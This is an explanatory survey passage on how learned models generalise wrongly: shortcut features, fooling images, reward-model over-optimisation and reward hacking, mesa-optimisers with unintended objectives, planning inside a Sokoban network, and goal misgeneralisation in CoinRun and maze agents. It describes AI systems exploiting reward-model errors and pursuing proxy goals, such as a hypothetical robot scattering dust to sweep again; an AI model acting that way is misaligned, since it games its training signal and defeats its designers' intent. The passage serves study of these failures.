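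Collecting more varied data requires less specific knowledge. If images come from many devices, the marks of any one device should predict the label less well. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of scanners that combine light and sound, cautions that this works only with enough images and a balance of devices across the labels. If one clinic sends mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones, adding a third clinic leaves the marks of the first two clinics' devices as predictive as before. Even a single device can cause this problem, because its sensors age. If researchers scan sick patients first and healthy ones a year later, the wear on the sensors becomes a clue to the diagnosis.

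### Training models to disagree

Designers who don't know what the shortcut is can try to make training produce several different rules and then choose between them. Independent training runs may all find the same rule, as Shah and colleagues' networks did, so methods for producing different rules penalise similarity. One method, DivDis, trains a network with several sets of outputs. All of them must fit the labels, but training penalises them if their answers on a second, unlabelled set of images are too closely related. Another method trains a collection of models and penalises them for responding to the same features.

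In the thick-pen case, the designers could use unlabelled images from the mail, where people write with all sorts of pens. One set of outputs might then classify by shape and the other by stroke width. The designers would look at an image that the two sets classify differently, such as a thin 3, and keep the set that classifies it correctly. They don't need to have thought of stroke width beforehand, but they do need unlabelled images that the two rules would label differently, and the right rule has to be among those that training finds. If the 3s in the training set were also all slanted, the two sets of outputs might learn width and slant instead of shape.

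In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the game in which an agent learned to head for the coin's usual place, the right-hand end of the level. Their method, ACE, is a proprietary product of the company Aligned AI. It first learned to tell rewarded moments from unrewarded ones in the original levels, where the coin never moved from that end. It then used unlabelled images from 50 new levels, with the coin in random places, to produce two candidate reward functions, one that gave a high score for reaching the coin and one that gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end. A person could compare a typical high-scoring image for each function and choose the one that rewarded reaching the coin.

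The agent then trained in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. The researchers tested it on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, using the average of both functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, using the function a person chose | 71.7% |

Having a person choose once between the two functions improved the result by about six percentage points over averaging them. The comparison with ordinary training is harder to interpret because the ordinarily trained agent had no practice in the new levels, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone. The choice was also unusually easy, since there were only two candidates and anyone can see whether a character has reached a coin.

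## What happens when a learned score is itself optimised

A person chose a learned score as the CoinRun agent's reward function, and the agent then trained to maximise it. A digit classifier's confidence can also serve as a target. A program that alters a blank image to raise network B's probability for 3 may well produce a thick smear. But even with an accurate network that has no obvious shortcut, the program usually produces an image that nobody would call a 3.

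### Climbing from a blank image

The program changes the image by the same method that training uses to change the weights, which now stay fixed. For each of the 784 pixels, it calculates how ln p would change if that pixel became slightly darker, where p is the probability of 3. It then makes each pixel slightly darker or lighter, whichever raises ln p, within the limits of black and white, and repeats the process. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) applied this method to three publicly available digit networks, starting from random noise. After 100 steps the images were still unrecognisable, but the networks classified them as the chosen digits with 100% confidence.

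A rough calculation shows why this is so easy. Suppose the network gives each digit a probability of 0.1 on the blank image, and that darkening any one of 392 pixels from white to black would add 0.05 to its output for 3 and leave the other nine outputs unchanged. Each pixel has little effect, but if the program darkens all 392 by 40%, the output for 3 rises by 392 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 7.84. The network's last step exponentiates the outputs, so the odds of a 3 grow by a factor of e^7.84, or about 2,500, and its probability reaches 99.6%. The 392 pixels could be scattered across the image rather than arranged in the shape of a 3.

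Training doesn't prevent this, because the loss is an average over the labelled images. MNIST contains no images of dust, so confident answers on them don't raise the loss. The network can get a low loss just by separating handwritten 3s from other handwritten digits. Real 3s then get a high score, but so may a vast number of other images that share whatever pattern sets 3s apart, and nothing in the program favours the few that look like handwriting.

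The labels don't determine which direction increases the learned score. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that someone could alter a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, identified a related problem in networks that replace negative sums with zero. When an input is scaled up far enough, such a network behaves like a linear function. With further scaling, the gap between its highest output and the others almost always keeps growing, and its confidence approaches 100%. Pixels have a limited range, so this applies less directly to images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding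 a suitably designed extra class prevents this overconfidence.

### Fooling images

The best-known demonstration is in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The researchers hoped to produce recognisable images using an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a change if the network's confidence rises. For digits, they used a version of LeNet that misclassified 0.94% of the MNIST test images. Within 50 generations, every run had produced images resembling static for all ten digits, each of which the network classified as the intended digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

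A second version of the algorithm produced more regular patterns. Images that the network classified as 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. These are real features of the digits, but the network assigned the labels even without the rest of the digit.

Labelling the fooling images is an obvious remedy, but it did not stop the algorithm from finding more. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class, much like Kumar's X, and put 6,000 fooling images in it. They retrained the network, evolved new images against it and added 1,000 of those to the class, repeating the process for 15 rounds. By the end, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the algorithm could still find new ones that the network misclassified with 99.99% confidence.

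The remedy worked better for a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, where one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspect that their synthetic patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

### Classifiers that are harder to fool

Adversarial training is a more systematic version of this remedy. A program alters each training image, within a fixed limit, to make the loss as high as possible, and the network is trained to give the original label anyway. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reported an MNIST network that remained more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks tested.

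However, adversarial training only constrains the network's outputs near real digits. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) started from noise and altered the image to raise the probability of a chosen digit. The results were unrecognisable, but the adversarially trained network still classified them with high confidence. Their model learned what each digit looks like and gave nearly equal probabilities to all ten when an image resembled none of them. It still classified 99.0% of ordinary test digits correctly, but it didn't scale well, and a preliminary version for the small photographs in CIFAR10 was only 54% accurate.

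Adversarial training has helped more with photographs. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) showed that maximising the class scores of an adversarially trained classifier can produce realistic images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) likewise says that raising a class score changes an image meaningfully if the classifier is robust, but not if it is an ordinary one. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* still uses adversarial training for this reason. Designers who plan to optimise a classifier's score can therefore train a classifier that is much better suited to this use, although a realistic image doesn't show that the score is correct for every input.

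### Reward models

Developers of language models optimise learned scores routinely. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a network called a reward model to predict these choices. If the reward model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers a is

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

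A lead of 2 points, for example, means a probability of 88%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the recorded choices, as it does with digits. The developers then use the score as a target for a language model, which takes the place of the program that changed the pixels.

Meaningless text can fool reward models, much as meaningless images can fool image classifiers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark scored optimised gibberish far higher than GPT-5's answers. Random gibberish scored very low, which suggests that the search had found exceptions rather than that the model gave high scores to unfamiliar text in general.

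### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

To measure how optimisation goes wrong, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, and asking people to judge every answer is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score (the reference score).

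The researchers optimised the learned score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the starting model. This is the average of ln(p/q) over the optimised system's answers, where p is the probability that the optimised system gives an answer and q is the probability that the starting model gives it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

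The reference score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting score as zero, these curves fit the reference score well:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain is gone | Twice the peak distance | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

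The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and would lose its whole gain at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model, so it can do more damage. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

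Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, a reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random errors in the learned score would not explain the fall. If the errors were independent, normally distributed and as variable as the true scores, an answer with a learned score 4 points above average would have an expected true score 2 points above average, so a higher learned score would still indicate a better answer.

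Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the reference score. The main limitation is that the reference score comes from another model, so the experiment doesn't measure mistakes that human labellers would make.

### What a given number of comparisons can support

Later work suggests that the rise and fall is general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) showed mathematically that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n.

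The most informative recent measurement is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how much improvement M comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The labels contain no information about answers that appear in no comparison, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best that any method can do is find the best of these. If K is the KL divergence, the average gain is at most

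σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most favourable case, where p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

The test used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak reference score grew roughly as √ln M. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

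### Staying close to the starting model

The most common countermeasure is to subtract from the learned score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. This keeps the language model's answers close to the kind that people compared. The penalty also fits Turner's view that a training signal can be useful without being safe to maximise.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the reference score at any given distance from the original model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that weaker optimisation doesn't make an unreliable score reliable.

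### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −3, the average is still 1, but the lowest score is −3.

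With best-of-n, neither ensemble method showed over-optimisation, even at 12,500 answers per prompt. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the final reference score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. Without the ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which reduced the final score considerably.

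Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, using human preferences for two of the three tasks. Models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different random seeds for their initial training on general text often gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16, and did so more than half the time on two of the tasks. Ensembles of such models worked better than single ones, but they couldn't correct errors that all the members shared. Language models trained against them still wrote summaries that were too long, or overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble averages out independent errors but converges on any bias its members share.

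A related method penalises unfamiliar answers directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, but with the penalty it kept rising.

### Labelling the new answers

The third approach is to stop treating the dataset as fixed. Developers collect comparisons of the optimised model's answers, retrain the reward model, and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

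k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so fresh labels add βd ln k to the reference score.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a larger reference model. After one round, the reference score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive beyond that point when each round restarted from the original language model. Restarting this way and pooling all the comparisons worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Language models that continued from an over-optimised version were hard to repair.

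Developers can also look for bad answers deliberately. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find poor, unfamiliar answers that a reward model scored highly, then added these to the reward model's training data. This made later reinforcement learning more stable. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists, among the field's most important open problems, the question of when optimising a learned reward is safe.

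### A wrong score or a wrong goal

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model's weights, so the model produces the same range of answers as before. A separate program then picks the answer with the highest learned score. If the reference score falls as n rises, a new goal in the language model can't be the cause. The program works as designed, but the learned score is wrong for answers that nobody checked.

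Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so a language model could also acquire a wrong goal of its own, perhaps even the goal of earning reward. This failure differs from over-optimisation, in which the model exploits errors in the reward model, because a reward model without errors would leave nothing to exploit. In CoinRun, the original reward was already correct, yet the agent learned the wrong goal and missed rewards it could have earned once the coin moved. An over-optimised language model instead earns more of the learned reward as its answers get worse.

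The reward model's own mistake is closer to network B's. If people judged every training comparison correctly, the reward model learned a rule that fits their judgements but fails outside the training data. By Ngo's first test, the language model's bad answers are then an outer failure, because the reward function it trained on scores them highly. Yet that reward function is wrong only because the reward model generalised badly from correct labels.

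## When a learned algorithm can be said to have a goal

Reinforcement learning might give a language model a goal of its own, or only habits that happened to earn a high score. To tell these apart, researchers need a definition of "goal" that they can apply to a network. Some definitions depend on what happens inside the network, and others only on how it behaves.

Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, distinguishes being optimised from being an optimiser. People have optimised bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't pursue goals as humans do. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet few people care about reproduction in itself. If most did, many more would donate sperm and eggs. So a system produced by selection may have no goal, and if it has one, the goal may differ from what the process selected for.

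A trained agent doesn't normally use the reward when it decides what to do, just as a digit reader doesn't use the labels. Mikulik points out that, at best, the agent contains a stand-in for the reward, and the stand-in can be wrong. Mikulik imagines an agent that learns to find the exit in mazes where every exit door is red. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, it might go to the door, blunder into walls, or go skilfully to the red objects.

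### Search as the mark of a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition, and a network it produces is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, if the network runs such a search itself. Programmers choose the objective for gradient descent, called the base objective. Nobody chooses the learned optimiser's own objective, called the mesa-objective, which is whatever objective training found that led to good performance on the base objective.

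Anything behaves as if it were maximising some score, so good results don't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, behaves as if it were maximising a score that is 1 for doing exactly what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for what a system appears from outside to pursue, and consider it uninformative for things like bottle caps.

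The paper says that image classifiers are not, in general, optimisers. This seems right for the digit network with 800 sums in its middle layer, which carries out the same fixed series of calculations for every image and never tries one answer, scores it and tries another. The paper acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser, so a program that picks the highest of the network's ten scores could be said to carry out a very short search. But if that were enough, nearly every classifier would have a goal, and the term would be of little use.

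Training may favour search when a task has many different cases. In a toy model from the paper, gradient descent can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the range of possible solutions. The task has N kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on building a search that can supply x bits in any situation, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

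(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 2 kinds of situation, the best x is 1, so search supplies 1 bit out of about 5,000. With 100 kinds, it supplies 50 out of 125. With 1,000 kinds, training does best by spending everything on search, which then supplies all 100 bits. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. If it is roughly right, a digit reader has little use for search, since one set of rules suits nearly every image, and a chess player has much more.

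### Objectives that agree only in training

A learned optimiser can do well in training without sharing the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, which could have any of these objectives:

| What the robot wants | Why it cleans in training | What could go wrong later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping a floor cleans it | It scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
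| To get dust into its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | It vacuums up the soil from a potted plant |
| To reduce the amount of stuff in existence | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns the truth and stops cleaning |

A robot whose goal is for less stuff to exist is useful as a cleaner only because its model of the world is wrong, so a more accurate model would make it clean worse. The learned objective could also be a slightly inaccurate copy of the intended one, because the network can't represent the intended objective exactly.

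More informative training data doesn't always help. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The reward arrives only after the delay, so the data shows that it comes from the lamp and not from the button. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants lamplight both press the button as often as they can. Training selects agents by what they do, so it doesn't favor either one. Unlike the thick-pen dataset, this data contains the right answer, but that doesn't affect which agent is selected.

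### A digit classifier that runs ten searches

In an online discussion of learned optimisers, one commenter said that a paper had already replaced an ordinary image classifier with one that optimises. This was almost certainly the paper by Schott and colleagues, whose MNIST classifier made no confident predictions on noise.

They trained ten separate models, each on images of a single digit. The model for 8s, for instance, learned to turn a short list of numbers z into a picture of an 8, G₈(z). To classify an image x, the program looks for the list that best explains the image under each digit y. Leaving out a constant, the score for that digit is

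ℓ(y) = max over z of [ −|x − G_y(z)|² / 2σ² − |z|² / 2 ]

The first term penalises differences between the model's picture and the image, with σ setting how much they count, and the second penalises unusual lists. For each digit, the program tries 8,000 random lists, then improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It chooses the digit that best explains the image. Across the ten digits, each image takes 80,000 random tries and 500 gradient steps.

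The commenter called this a mesa-optimiser and expected future systems to work almost entirely this way. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a mesa-optimiser would run one search per image, not ten, and that the searches' objectives differ from the training objective. The training objective is to label digits correctly, but the search with the model for 8s looks for the best 8-like explanation even when the image is a 3.

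The number of searches probably doesn't matter, since the ten together amount to one search over combinations of a digit and a list. The mismatch of objectives is a better objection. But the main reason not to count the classifier is that Schott and colleagues wrote the search themselves. Training produced only the models that the search uses, so the classifier is not evidence that gradient descent tends to produce searches. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hand-written search might make learned search less likely, because it leaves less for the network to do.

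The classifier also shows that search alone implies little about an algorithm's goals. It searches for a good explanation of the image it is given, but it would do nothing to get images that are easier to explain, because it searches only over explanations, not actions.

### A network that lines up fives

Image registration means finding matching points in two images, such as brain scans from before and after an operation. The traditional method searches for a smooth distortion of one image that makes it as similar as possible to the other, which can take nearly an hour for two detailed scans. A neural network trained with the same similarity measure as its loss can learn to output the distortion directly.

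One researcher trained a very small network on pairs of MNIST 5s. The network has about 161,000 weights and calculates how far to move each pixel. It runs nine times on each pair, and each run after the first starts from the image the previous run produced, so the network can correct its own work. The researcher thought this might amount to internal optimisation but did not know whether the weights contained an objective.

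The researcher found that the network behaved oddly on other digits. Given two 7s, it sometimes bent the first into something like a 5 and then fitted that 5 to the second 7. The researcher tentatively suggested that the network first makes its input look familiar and only then reduces the difference. But a network that has only ever moved the strokes of 5s might also produce this result by pushing ink towards the places where 5s usually have it, without representing any objective.

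### Goals inferred from behaviour

Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour. They say that a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the system performs that task well there, whether or not it represents the goal or wants anything. They provisionally call a system capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little tuning compared with training from scratch. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead.

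Read literally, this definition applies even to a network that only turns images into digits. Suppose network B receives digits written with all sorts of pens. Its behaviour is consistent with the task of calling thick digits 3s and sorting the rest by shape, and a little training on thin 3s would presumably correct it. By the definition, then, B's goal has misgeneralised. Shah and colleagues also ask that the other goal be a "non-trivial task", which leaves some room to exclude B.

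Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a statistical test. They compare two explanations for a trajectory τ, the record of what a system did. Either the system is an agent pursuing some reward function R, or it is a device following some fixed rule d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules

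Here η is the probability of each reward function or rule before seeing the trajectory. A system's goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

For example, suppose a system crosses ten squares of a grid and has four possible moves on each. If the system is a device whose rule assigns a random move to every square, any particular route has a probability of (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose it is an agent that wants to reach one of 100 squares, makes the best move 90% of the time and otherwise picks another at random. A direct route to one of those squares then has a probability of at least 0.9¹⁰/100, or about 0.0035, which is over 3,600 times as high as under the device explanation. If half the moves were wrong for every possible goal, the route would be about 39 times as likely under the device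 explanation as under the agent explanation.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was an agent when the system took a competent route to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when the system had memorised one path and got stuck if it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. They also stress that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a learned optimiser.

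The three definitions would probably classify some familiar machines like this:

| Machine | Hubinger and colleagues: does it search? | Shah and colleagues: is it consistent with a goal? | Langosco and colleagues: is it more like an agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | No, it makes one comparison | Yes, keeping a room warm, if that isn't too trivial | Depends on the priors, since "heat below 20°C" is also a simple rule |
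| Digit classifier | Not usually | Yes, reading digits | Unclear, since the test is meant for reinforcement learning |
| Chess program with hand-written search | Yes, but the search isn't learned | Yes, winning, if it plays well | Almost certainly |

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any mouse could. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, the mouse might want that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that measures of goal-directedness only describe how well a formal model fits a system.

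If two descriptions of an algorithm's goal predict the same actions in every situation that could arise, designers don't need to know which is correct. If the descriptions predict different actions, as "reach doors" and "reach red things" do when the doors are blue, designers can often run an experiment to find out which is correct.

A strict structural definition may miss dangerous systems that only sometimes search. One forum commenter imagined a prisoner who spends 23 hours a day on ordinary activities and one hour planning an escape. The guards should worry about him almost as much as about a prisoner who thinks of nothing else. Another commenter replied that the definition still affects which remedy to try, because looking for objectives in the weights can succeed only if dangerous systems represent them explicitly.

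### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The most detailed attempt to find such a structure concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, lists the network's rewards: 10 for solving the level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. The network learned from these rewards without a built-in game model or search procedure.

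*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network whose behaviour looks like planning. It paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to calculate. The researchers could also predict its moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans of an agent that pushes boxes to targets on a board, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. From the activity at one square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes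 that received only the board. The predictions for all the squares mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait before its first move.

A probe may detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. Then they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent often solved the level by the long route instead. The effect was largest in the third and last layer:

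| Route that the researchers tried to change | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another network of this design plans. Its memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

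The network builds routes from both ends. Some weights mark the first squares next to boxes and targets, and others extend the routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one route is left.

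The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. When they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

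### Whether the planner has a represented goal

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimiser, and therefore that such agents exist. The evidence that it plans is very strong, but there is weaker evidence that it explicitly represents an objective, which the structural definition also requires. Taufeeque and colleagues don't describe a separate component that scores finished plans and picks the best. The numbers that record a route also help determine, by their size, whether the route survives. The researchers call this "sort of a value function" in their slides. The lack of a separate component may be only weak evidence against an explicit objective, since *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that researchers shouldn't expect to find a distinct optimiser module in a network.

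The network's preferences also differ slightly from the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a short route is worth more than a long one, but the network's numbers along a route don't reflect its length. The network tends to take short routes because their two ends usually meet sooner, which lets them suppress competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. Taking short routes is probably part of the network's goal under the behavioural definitions, but probably not under the structural one, because the preference comes from how the search runs and not from anything the search scores.

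It is also unclear what the network identifies as a target. The weights that start its routes respond to the colours of nearby pixels, so it might well plan a route to anything with a target's colours. If so, its planning depends on the same kind of learned recognition that a digit classifier uses, and could fail in the same way.

The Sokoban network has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The evidence for language models is much thinner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model agent that had to reach a given place on a grid. Using probes, Arghal and colleagues found a rough internal map that included the agent's position and destination, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. But a system can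 represent where a place is without having the goal of getting there. Arghal and colleagues say there is still no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

By inspecting a small network, researchers can now show that it makes plans and that changing a plan changes its behaviour. Inspection has been less useful for discovering an unknown goal. Bush and colleagues knew the rules of Sokoban and could guess which concepts a planner would need, but nobody has a comparable list for a system that might have almost any goal. Even a complete account of a planner's machinery might not reveal what it would pursue in a setting where cues that usually occur together no longer do. For now, the most direct way to find out is to put the system in such a setting and watch what it does.

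## Experiments with game-playing agents given correct rewards

Video games suit this kind of test because a researcher can move an object to separate two cues that always appeared together in training. The agents in these experiments train by reinforcement learning, so they have no fixed labelled dataset. Their actions determine which situations they meet, and they receive rewards instead of correct answers. The rewards are correct in that the designers would be happy with an agent that earned as much reward as possible.

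The ambiguity arises anyway, because an agent can explore only the levels it plays. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, the agent will never find a coin anywhere else, however much it explores. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" then earn the same rewards, just as networks A and B have the same loss on the thick-pen images.

### A coin that was always in the same place

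Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. They adapted games from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels, and gave their agents only the pixels on the screen. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end next to a wall.

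The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It got some coins by accident, so the researchers also measured how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. It missed the visible coin less often than that, which may mean that coins attracted it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs, and their agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

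The fault became much rarer when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In the replication, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins wherever they were. These remedies are easy to apply, but someone first has to realise that the coin's position matters.

Running to the end of the level is consistent with more than one wrong goal, such as moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

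The training method also trains a second component, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses these predictions to help train the component that chooses the moves. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different proxies. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's predictions would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

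### Cheese, gems and keys

A second game puts a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The mice did better with larger regions, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. A little variety had been enough in CoinRun, so it is hard to predict how much variety an agent will need.

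In the next test, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way to the gem. Whether the agent generalised correctly depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek yellow things or lines.

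In the last game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so only half the keys could.

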